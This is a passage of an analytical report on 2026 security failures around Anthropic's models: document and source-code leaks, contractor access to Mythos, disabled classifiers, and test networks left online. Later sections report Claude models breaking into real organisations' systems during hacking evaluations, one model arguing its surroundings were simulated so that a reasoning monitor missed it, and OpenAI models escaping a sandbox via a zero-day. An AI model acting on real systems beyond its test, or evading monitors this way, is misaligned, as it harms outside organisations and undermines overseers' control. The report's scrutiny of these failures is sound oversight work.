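Other reports from Friday 27 March support most of this. ShareCompare (2026) reported that by 3.15 p.m. GMT, less than two hours after the New York market opened, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were down about 5.5 per cent each, Netskope 6.3 and Tenable 8.3. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, reporters at Oninvest, cited larger falls from Bloomberg of 7.8 per cent for CrowdStrike at its lowest point, 8.2 for Palo Alto Networks and 9.5 for Zscaler. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had recovered slightly by the time Oninvest published. None of these figures reaches 11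 per cent, but they come from different moments and don't cover all seven companies. About 6 per cent is a reasonable figure for the fall in the three largest companies.

It is less certain how much of the fall the leak caused, because the sector was already doing badly. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova report that one cybersecurity fund lost 6.1 per cent that Friday, bringing its loss since January to more than 20 per cent. Higgins notes that Zscaler fell heavily again on the following Monday and was by then down around 40 per cent for the year. Security shares had also dropped in February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. XTB thought this tool was still partly responsible for the March sell-off. Still, the leak very probably triggered the fall, since Fortune published late on Thursday and the shares fell the next morning.

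Several analysts thought investors had misunderstood the news. Todd Weller of the investment bank Stephens called the fall a buying opportunity. Joe Taigai, a fund manager whose funds held shares in some cybersecurity companies, asked why a new cyber threat should hurt the companies best placed to fight it. In a research note quoted by ShareCompare, the bank Berenberg argued that the functions under discussion were "not new in principle", since Claude could already help developers find and fix flaws in their code. But CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* describes another large fall in April, two days after Anthropic officially announced what Mythos could do. This suggests that the leak partly brought forward a reaction that was coming anyway.

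Whether the analysts were right matters little for judging the leak, because information that can cut several large companies' share prices by 5 per cent or more in a day is valuable even if investors later decide they overreacted. Anyone who found the draft before Fortune did could have bet against those shares. There is no evidence that anyone did, but Anthropic hasn't said who opened the file in the days it was exposed. This would have taken less skill than any other misuse of the draft, and the victims would have been investors with no connection to Anthropic.

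### The suspicion of a publicity stunt

Some people wondered whether the leak was an accident, since it made Anthropic's next product sound extraordinarily powerful. XTB's third explanation was that Anthropic had leaked the draft to improve sentiment about AI while investors were losing faith in it. Rod Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, left open whether Mythos was 80 per cent breakthrough and 20 per cent "marketing theater" or the other way round. Jadvani, in *Was Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Actually a Marketing Stunt?*, raised the same suspicion about the source code leak a few days later.

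Gizmodo gives the best reasons for suspicion. AI companies often talk up the dangers of their models, which also advertises how capable the models are. Around the time of the leak, The Information reported that Anthropic was considering going public later in the year, and a company would like potential investors to hear about a secret and very powerful model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", but he was a competitor and was talking about the official campaign, not the leak.

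These points show that Anthropic stood to gain from the attention. But an accidental leak would have brought the same attention, so the gain is only weak evidence that the leak was deliberate. Gizmodo concludes that there is little reason to think Anthropic left the files out for someone to find, because the oversight was so embarrassing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also treats the leak as an accident, but its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Gizmodo's judgement is more persuasive because the site was openly suspicious of the company's motives.

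The details also fit an accident better than a planned leak. Someone planning a leak would have had no reason to include the executives' retreat, the parental-leave image or two drafts that gave the model different names. Anthropic also had a particular reason to avoid looking insecure that week. On the day Fortune's stories ran, a judge temporarily stopped the Pentagon from labelling the company a security risk, and the leak immediately gave Michael something to use against the company. If Anthropic wanted publicity for Mythos, it could have announced the model, as it did twelve days later.

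Another version of the theory held that the documents were fakes. On 2 April people on X and Reddit shared a screenshot, made to look like a post on the Claude blog, in which Anthropic appeared to admit that both leaks were an April Fools' prank and that a small team had planted the 3,000 files in a system left open on purpose. Thompson (2026) could not find where the text came from and rated the claim false in *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*, a fact check for Lead Stories. Anthropic told her that the source-code leak was a human error. The company had already asked GitHub to take down copies of the code, which it would have had little reason to do if the code were fake. A caption shared with the screenshot said that the Mythos model was made up as well, but Anthropic released it to its first partners five days later.

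## The Claude Code source code published by mistake

On 31 March 2026, five days after Fortune's stories about Mythos, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code that exposed the program's original source code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had sent the revealing file to everyone who installed the update, so this time nobody had to search an open data store. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced the find on X in a post that got more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News (2026).

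### The software around the model

Claude Code is a programming assistant that developers run from a command line. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as an agent that can run tasks, change files and automate parts of a developer's work. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* puts Claude Code's run-rate revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, at more than $2.5 billion.

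Claude Code consists of a model, which runs on Anthropic's servers, and a program called a harness, which runs on the developer's computer. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness combines the developer's request, the relevant files and Anthropic's standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a request to open a file or run a command, the harness does so and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is finished. The harness also contains some of the guardrails on what the model may do.

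A good harness can make the same model much more useful. In *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Jenkins (2026) suggests that much of Claude Code's value lies in its harness. But Anthropic has to give every customer a copy of the harness, so it normally ships a compressed version that still runs but is very hard to read.

### How the original code got into the package

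Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers download and update software. Its engineers write the program in the TypeScript language, in many files with readable names and comments. A tool called a bundler combines and compresses these files. It can also produce a source map, the kind of debugging file that exposed Apple's App Store code in 2025. Some source maps include the full original source code.

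The engineers then run a command that packs and uploads the release. According to an npm guide for developers, this command includes every file in the current folder unless the project's settings restrict it. A project can list either the files to leave out or the files to include. Listing the files to include is safer, because with a list of exclusions, any file that nobody thought about is published.

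Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8-megabyte source map. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) attributes this to a missing or incomplete exclusion list. If that is right, the mistake resembles the one on Anthropic's website, where files were also public unless someone restricted them.

Accounts differ on where the readable code was. Xie writes that the source map contained all of it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The map was easily big enough to hold half a million lines of code, which would probably take up about 20 megabytes. Axios' version would be worse for Anthropic, because the company would also have left the storage open to strangers.

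Xie and Ng both partly blame Bun, the software Anthropic uses to build Claude Code. Xie cites a bug in Bun, while Ng cites its default settings. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, has said that the bug was not the cause. Anthropic had recently bought Bun, so Sumner isn't neutral, but the bug report Xie cites is about a development web server, which has little to do with packaging.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a simpler explanation. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes him as writing that the release process had "a few manual steps" and that "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". He said much the same in a post that ITPro quotes, adding that the step should have been better automated and that such mistakes are never one individual's fault. He didn't identify the step in either post.

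### What readers learned

Developers quickly analyzed the code. The Hacker News describes a memory system for tasks too long for the model to take in at once, a way of splitting work among agents, and a background agent called KAIROS that fixes errors without waiting for instructions. Axios reports that the code contained dozens of switches for features Anthropic appeared to have built but not released, along with internal data on model performance.

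Paz, the LayerX researcher who had found the Mythos draft, told Nolan that the code was further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch Capybara, the other name in that draft. The new model apparently had a larger context window, so it could take in more text at once, and Paz thought there would probably be "fast" and "slow" versions. This added little to what the draft had already revealed.

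He was more concerned about internal APIs, the interfaces through which Anthropic's systems communicate. Knowing how they work could help a sophisticated attacker look for ways around the company's safeguards. Claude Code also condenses long sessions to save space, and the security company Straiker, quoted in The Hacker News, worried that an attacker who can read how it does this can write malicious instructions designed to survive the process.

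The code also contained a defence against distillation. Claude Code could insert descriptions of fake tools into its requests, so that a competitor who trained a model on the traffic would be using bad data. A competitor who has read the code can presumably filter out the fake tools.

The leak did not expose model weights, which the harness doesn't need. Anthropic said that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Xie reports that the source map contained addresses of internal databases and classes these as hardcoded secrets. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement, because an address without a password is not a credential.

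Anthropic's commercial loss is debatable. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* points out that OpenAI deliberately publishes the code of its comparable tool, Codex CLI. Outsiders had also partly reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak. Axios therefore thinks the main novelty was the roadmap of unreleased features. That seems right, but the roadmap loses value as the features come out, and competitors can keep learning from the half a million lines of working code after that.

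### Which safeguard should have caught it

Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. He told Nolan that large companies usually have several checks before code goes out, "like a vault requiring several keys to open", but that at Anthropic a single misconfiguration or misclick seemed to have been enough to expose the code. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed the normal safeguards, and called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

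The reply is probably true, and no outsider broke in. But it addresses only Paz's guess about a shortcut. If the staff followed the normal process and the source code still went out, either the process had no check for this mistake or the check failed. That is arguably worse for a company's security than a shortcut, which a manager can deal with by disciplining the employee, because a process without a check will fail again even when everyone follows it.

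Cherny's explanation supports the same conclusion. A person had to carry out a step correctly, and apparently no other safeguard stopped the release when they didn't. This is similar to Paz's complaint about missing keys.

A check would have been easy to add. npm offers a dry run, which lists what a release would contain without publishing it, and a short script could reject any package containing a source map. Xie built a scanner for such mistakes and tested it on a small replica of the Claude Code project. It raised ten warnings, two of them critical, and would have blocked publication at each of its three levels of strictness. The test shows that software could easily detect this mistake, but it is little evidence of how the scanner would do on unfamiliar ones, because Xie designed the replica knowing what had gone wrong.

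Xie concludes that no automated check examined the contents of the finished package, which may be slightly too strong. *Reading Leaked Claude Code Source Code*, a set of notes on the code, says that the build process searched finished releases for secret model names. The notes are a weak source, but the code also contained an "Undercover Mode", which told Claude not to reveal internal information when Anthropic's staff used it on public projects. Anthropic had evidently thought about leaks of particular words, but it seems to have given less thought to publishing all the source code by mistake.

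Xie also suspects that AI made the mistake more likely. Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to the product, and Xie argues that coding tools are good at adding what a user asks for but rarely check that something is absent. The argument is plausible in general, but there is no evidence that Claude wrote the faulty packaging settings, and Cherny blamed a manual step.

A similar leak had happened before, which is the most damaging fact for Anthropic. In February 2025, according to Nolan, an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. BeyondMachines attributes that exposure to a source map too, citing analysis by outside developers. A copyright notice Anthropic sent the following month supports this, because it quotes a developer who said he had built his own assistant from TypeScript "extracted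 from the official Claude Code package", and a properly compressed package shouldn't contain any TypeScript.

NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* says that Anthropic fixed the problem in 2025 but it came back in version 2.1.88. Software teams commonly guard against this with a regression test, an automatic check that fails if an old bug returns. Either Anthropic never wrote one for this bug, or the test didn't cover the way the source map got into the release the second time.

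The Claude Code leak is better evidence about Anthropic's engineering than the website leak. The website leak may have been a web team's mistake, but this package was built and released by the engineers of Claude Code, one of the company's most important products. They had already seen that a stray source map could expose source code. The leak is still only indirect evidence about how well Anthropic protects its model weights, because a release process is meant to make files public.

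Cherny said that the team had improved its automation and had more changes on the way. NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* quotes his remedy, which was to go faster rather than add process, with "more automation & claude checking the results". Ng recommends nearly the opposite, a checklist and a person who inspects the package before each release. Cherny has the better case for this mistake, since a script avoids the errors people make when they get tired or forget. But a fixed rule against source maps would be more dependable than a language model's judgement, and Cherny's remark doesn't make clear which of the two the team chose.

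By June Anthropic was relying on Claude for much more of this work. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 June that Cherny had told a conference that Claude Code was writing itself and doing its own security review. Three days later Fortune (2026) described a team of Claude instances that reviewed proposed code changes and caught "pretty much every bug", though a human still gave final approval. Such reviews might not have prevented the March leak because, as Xie points out, the source map was a legitimate product of the build and became a problem only when it went into the package.

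### Removing the copies

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 and moved to 2.1.89, because npm does not allow reuse of a version number. By then developers had copied the code to GitHub, so Anthropic invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to take down infringing copies.

It had done the same in 2025. In a notice of 10 March that year, Anthropic (2025) named one repository (a project's folder of code on GitHub) and stated that all or most of its forks, the copies made by other users, also infringed. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 438. After a second notice from Anthropic (2025), GitHub removed 15 more, the network around the assistant whose author had extracted the TypeScript.

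In 2026 Anthropic made the same claim about a far larger network, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. Many had nothing to do with the leak. PiunikaWeb reports that developers who had only forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which contains examples and documentation, received notices too. Cherny said this was "not intentional". According to Jenkins, Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. So the clean-up also went wrong because nobody had checked what a routine procedure would affect.

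It also failed to stop the code from spreading. In early April The Hacker News still found a public copy with 82,000 forks. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had meanwhile used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python and published the result as Claw-Code. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* calls it the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. Jenkins doubts that copyright law offers Anthropic a clear remedy. US law protects human authorship, and Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code. No court has tested whether Claw-Code infringes, and it was still online at the end of April.

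Criminals exploited interest in the leak. The security company Zscaler found a repository that supposedly contained the leaked code but installed data-stealing software on the computer of anyone who ran it.

### The reaction in Congress

On 2 April Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat who works on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Amodei about the leaks. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that he called Claude "a critical part of our national security operations" and warned that the country would lose its edge if someone replicated it. He asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and its exposure to further attacks. He also asked why Anthropic had rolled back some internal safety protocols.

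Gottheimer's letter opened by supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, so he was not looking for a reason to attack the company. But his warning applies better to a theft of model weights than to this leak, because a rival with the harness still needs a model as good as Claude to use with it. He had a stronger case when he urged Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from distilling its models, since the leaked code described one of its defences against distillation.

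Anthropic gave Axios the same statement about a packaging issue that it had given other reporters. In May the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *RELEASE* (2026) praised the company for acting on his concerns about a different matter, non-disclosure agreements that had kept organisations testing Mythos from sharing the vulnerabilities they found.

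## Failures at outside partners: contractor access to Mythos and misconfigured tests

Anthropic's two leaks in March exposed documents and code, but neither let anyone run a Claude model. In April 2026, a few outsiders ran Claude Mythos Preview without permission through a third-party environment, a computer system belonging to a contractor, vendor or test partner that people can use to access a lab's models. In July, Anthropic disclosed a different failure at another partner, whose test machines had an internet connection that nobody had noticed.

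Labs can hardly avoid giving outsiders some access. Contractors talk with a model and rate the conversations so that the lab can train it on their judgements, and specialist companies test new models in ways the lab's own staff might not think of. The lab's security then depends partly on how carefully these outside firms choose their staff and manage their computers.

### The Discord group

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) was the first to report, on 21 April, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since 7 April. Anthropic had announced the model that day and launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gave partners the model for defensive work. Tech Brew (2026) put the number of partners at more than 40 and noted that the forum's members had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cyber-defence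 agency.

Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisal. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account. A live demonstration is hard to fake, so there is little doubt that the group could use Mythos. The demonstration is weaker evidence of how they got in, and that part of the account presumably rests on what the person told Bloomberg.

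The forum was a private group on the chat service Discord, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported two days later. The group used this member's access and guessed the model's online location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models. According to Tom's Hardware, this information included the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that the members were mainly interested in learning about unreleased models, so they had probably been looking for something like Mythos before it appeared.

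The group doesn't seem to have done much with Mythos. Tom's Hardware reports that they gave it simple tasks, such as creating websites, and avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The claim of harmless use seems to come from the group's side, and no outsider has confirmed it. If the group did avoid notice this way, Anthropic was better at detecting dangerous requests than unauthorized users.

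Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

### Why a guess could work

Knowing where a model is should not be enough to use it. A well-designed service checks who is making a request and then whether that person may use what they asked for. The contractor probably passed the identity check with a genuine account. The permission check must have been missing or too loose, because otherwise the service would have refused the request even though the contractor had guessed the model's location correctly.

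Kyars (2026) argues in a blog post that a company should make sure unauthorized credentials can't open a model, even if the person using them knows exactly where to find it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly blames the practice of restricting a model through vendor environments rather than technical controls. Kyars suggests that the practice had survived because letting contractors try out a new model used to be routine, and the procedures had not been updated for a model that people might want to steal access to.

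A hidden address gave even less protection here than it had given Anthropic's website files in March. Those addresses contained a long string that nobody could realistically guess, whereas a new model's name tends to resemble earlier names.

The naming formats stolen from Mercor made the guess easier. A company would probably rank such formats near the bottom of what it needs to protect, and they were useful only in combination with a login at a different company. A lab with many vendors therefore has to worry about what an attacker could assemble from several small losses, and no single vendor can see all of them.

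### Anthropic's account in August

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 14 August in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises it. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a flaw had let a few workers at data-labelling vendors obtain an API key. They had used it to run models their work didn't require, including Mythos Preview. This access was available for several weeks and included Mythos for about two of them.

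ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform. The contractors went through the vendor environment and not through the production API that ordinary customers use. Both summaries agree that they did not get model weights or customer data.

Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But the contractors had already had Mythos for about two weeks, and Anthropic found out only because someone told it. The response is good evidence that Anthropic can revoke access quickly, but no evidence that it can detect misuse by people with working credentials.

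The contractors also had a less restricted model than paying customers normally get. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons, but these were not blocking anything on the route the contractors used. The same was true for everyone on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate its models. From May 2025 until April 2026, about 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges there without the blocking classifiers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged.

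Outside vendors had vetted these 50,000 people, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example testing the models' defences. RAND lists getting one's own candidate hired among the methods of state intelligence services, but at these vendors an attacker would have needed far fewer resources than a state has.

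Anthropic then had a Claude model search the human messages in all the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This makes serious harm unlikely, though the model could have missed a dangerous conversation.

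Anthropic's previous Risk Report, in February, had not treated the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. That omission probably explains more about the failure than the particular flaw does, because a company that doesn't think of a platform as dangerous has little reason to check which models people can reach from it.

### Whether the two accounts describe one event

None of these sources says the contractors in the August report were the Discord group. The Next Web and ai.rud.is describe the API key incident without mentioning Discord or Mercor, and the press reports from April don't mention a flaw in a data collection platform.

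| | Press reports in April | Anthropic's report in August |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A private Discord group, including a worker at an Anthropic contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | A flaw in a data collection platform that yielded an API key |
| Time with Mythos | From 7 April until at least about 21 April | About two weeks |
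| How it came out | An anonymous person spoke to Bloomberg | An outside tip in April |
| End of the access | Still open, according to Bloomberg | Within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |

The dates fit closely. Bloomberg published exactly two weeks after the launch, and the outside tip could easily have been a reporter's request for comment. The August account might also explain how amateurs got hold of Mythos on its first day. If the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos was available for only the last two, they may already have been using the route when the model was launched.

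The two ways in are also compatible, because a program needs both an address to send its requests to and a key that authorises them. Bloomberg's source may have described how the group found the address, while Anthropic described how it got the key. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security* reports that the Discord group used contractors' shared accounts and API keys, which would connect the two descriptions. But the page is on a security vendor's own website, a poor source for a detail missing from Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of Bloomberg.

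Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, which is hard to reconcile with containment within 90 minutes if Bloomberg had alerted Anthropic. The group may have lost access between its last conversation with the reporter and publication, or the tip may have come from someone else.

The accounts probably describe one event. If they describe two, Anthropic's position is worse, because people would have reached Mythos through the company's vendors in two separate ways in the same month, and the August account would cover only one of them.

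### Lindner's inference about China

Lindner, the Contrast Security executive who said that China had already breached Mythos, argued from the Discord story that if a random online group could get in, a far more capable intelligence service could too. He also thought that although only about 40 companies officially had the model, thousands of their employees probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

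The argument from numbers is sound as far as it goes. Suppose 3,000 people have access and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

With a one-in-10,000 chance each, it falls to 26 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a lab can't rely on everyone being trustworthy when many people have access. The group seems to have got in through one of Anthropic's vendors, not through the 40 companies. This strengthens Lindner's argument, because the vendors' workforce was even larger, although probably not all of the 50,000 people on the feedback platforms could have reached Mythos.

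However, a high chance that some outsider gets in does not imply a high chance that China does. The Discord group's main advantage was a member in the right job, and hackers already had the naming formats from Mercor. A state service could have obtained both, and it would certainly have had the motive, but it would also have had to choose this route and succeed in the weeks when it was open. Lindner presented his reasoning as proof that China had used Mythos, but it supports only the claim that China could have. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, drew the safer conclusion that the next people to get in this way might be criminals.

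Others have tried to get at AI models through a lab's partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves stole an API key from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and used $600,000 in AI credits. In early May, METR also learned that attackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might be seeking access to frontier models.

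There is a little evidence against Lindner's claim. In a September report on cyber operations that abused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the attackers had used its smaller models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But Anthropic may have missed some. It had not noticed the contractors until the tip, and an intelligence service would presumably be at least as careful as a Discord group to avoid suspicious requests. Whether China used Mythos in April is unknown.

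Lindner's word "breached" also doesn't distinguish between using a model and having its weights. A stolen API key works only until Anthropic cancels it, whereas stolen weights work indefinitely. No one has reported that the contractors or the Discord group reached the systems that hold the weights. Even if Lindner was right about China, it would have lost access when Anthropic closed the route.

But it could have kept the outputs, which might be valuable for distillation. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it unlikely that the contractors used the key for biological weapons, and distillation is by far his greatest worry. In its August report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in high-risk abilities from them. Over two weeks, 10,000 transcripts is about 30 an hour, which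 a simple script could manage. The published summaries don't include the number of requests the contractors made.

### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its tests of how well Claude can hack. In these exercises, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic switches off the safeguards in its released models to measure what the model can do without them. The exercise is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers from the practice network.

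Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of the practice networks built by an outside company, Irregular, were connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. In three incidents, which involved three different models including Mythos 5, Claude reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, it obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

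Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and also called the fault a misconfiguration. It said neither company knew about the open connection until the review in July, but it did not explain who had misunderstood what. Perhaps each company assumed the other had blocked the connection or checked that it was blocked. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Irregular said only that its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency".

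OpenAI had reported a similar incident on 21 July. Its models used a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw, to get out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed, and went on to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Claude didn't have to break out, because the path was already open. Axios corrected its own story to make clear that, by Anthropic's account, Anthropic's models had not "escaped". The difference matters for judging each lab's security because an unknown flaw is difficult to guard against, while someone could have found the missing barrier in Anthropic's case by checking for it.

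The UK's AI Security Institute reported a third case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 also acted against real targets. In this case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the models were disposed to do). It withdrew part of that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). After further tests, it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss signs that the systems were real. But it still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

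### Why nobody noticed for months

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations concerned. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything either.

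The fault went unnoticed for about three months, although the evidence was in Anthropic's own records. Once Anthropic looked for the damage, it found it within two days. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. By ai.rud.is's reading of the August report, Anthropic's monitors checked 0.2 per cent of this kind of traffic. If they picked whole runs at random at that rate, they had about a 1 per cent chance of picking any of the six. If they picked single requests instead, they were more likely to see part of a break-in, but it would have been harder to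 tell apart from the rest of the hacking exercise, most of which also looks like hacking.

Finding the open connection itself would have been much easier. Someone could have tried to load an outside web page from the practice machines before the exercise began, and the attempt should have failed. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents begins with checking every path to the internet beforehand, and also includes monitoring the tests live and reading the network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic conceded in the August post that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

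In early April, Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because it considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The contractors used Mythos that same month. Anthropic later wrote that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". While it strengthened its own systems, it seems to have paid much less attention to what people and models could do from its partners' systems.

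The August post is less convincing where it claims that Anthropic's internal security did not contribute to the incidents, since they happened in someone else's environment. Earlier in the post, Anthropic calls them a failure of operational security. Irregular may have left the connection open, but Anthropic chose the partner, supplied a model without its usual safeguards and did not check that the network was closed.

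It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to running hacking exercises without internet access by default, verifying this before every evaluation, and keeping API keys outside the test environment. It also asks testers to tell the model what it must not touch, as an instruction rather than a description of its surroundings, and to watch the run live so that they can stop it.

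Live monitoring matters because reviewing transcripts afterwards can miss an incident even when the review includes the relevant transcripts. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents, and those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. One kind that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning included an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A check on the network connection avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning.

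### The letters from Congress

On 10 August, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 lawmakers backed the letter to OpenAI. The letter to Anthropic, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published, has 22 signatures. In it, the lawmakers asked for the logs and for answers to 17 sets of questions, including whether Anthropic had verified the integrity of its partner's environment and why Irregular hadn't detected the incidents.

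Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. He pointed out that the incidents had gone undetected for three months and that the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement, and argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

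He is probably right about the systems Anthropic had in July. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had published an embarrassing discovery, though it describes its review as proactive and did find the incidents without a complaint from any victim. If OpenAI had published later, the connection might have stayed open much longer. thezvi makes the same criticism, noting that Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to argue that its models are under control, yet failed to notice that its test machines were online.

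Casar also raised OpenAI's case. OpenAI had acknowledged that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated the matter. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had likewise seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. The answer would show whether nobody had checked or someone had and did nothing, which would require different remedies.

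He also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. A week later the company disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same test partner. The July search had missed a set of transcripts of test runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR. The earliest known incident had therefore gone undetected for about seven months rather than three.

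Anthropic then extended its search far beyond its hacking tests, to some 481 million transcripts, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The company found no other case as serious. This is a much stronger assurance than Anthropic could give in July, although it again comes from the company itself. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have at least eight weeks, wide access to transcripts and permission to question employees about confidential matters.

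## How Anthropic says it protects model weights

According to Anthropic, the contractors who ran Mythos with a stolen key in April never reached the model's weights. Anthropic protects the weights with stricter measures than it applied to its website or vendors, and it has published a short description of those measures. Nearly everything known about them comes from the company, so the description is better evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do than of how well the measures work.

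Anthropic calls its current level of protection ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which includes safeguards against misuse as well as security for the weights. In February, ASL-3 applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, among others, but not to the smaller Haiku 4.5. Earlier editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, listed required controls for each level. Anthropic came to see these lists as too rigid and stopped writing them for future models. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July, keeps the ASL labels only for protections Anthropic already has. The company still used the ASL-3 label for weight security in the August Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is.

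### The ten controls

Anthropic published a list of ten security controls on 10 February in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It repeated the list later that month in its *Risk Report* (2026), and again in August. The controls are meant to cover six routes to the weights: employees' computers, suppliers, physical intrusion, the cloud systems Anthropic rents, accounts whose privileges an attacker expands, and the final copying of the data.

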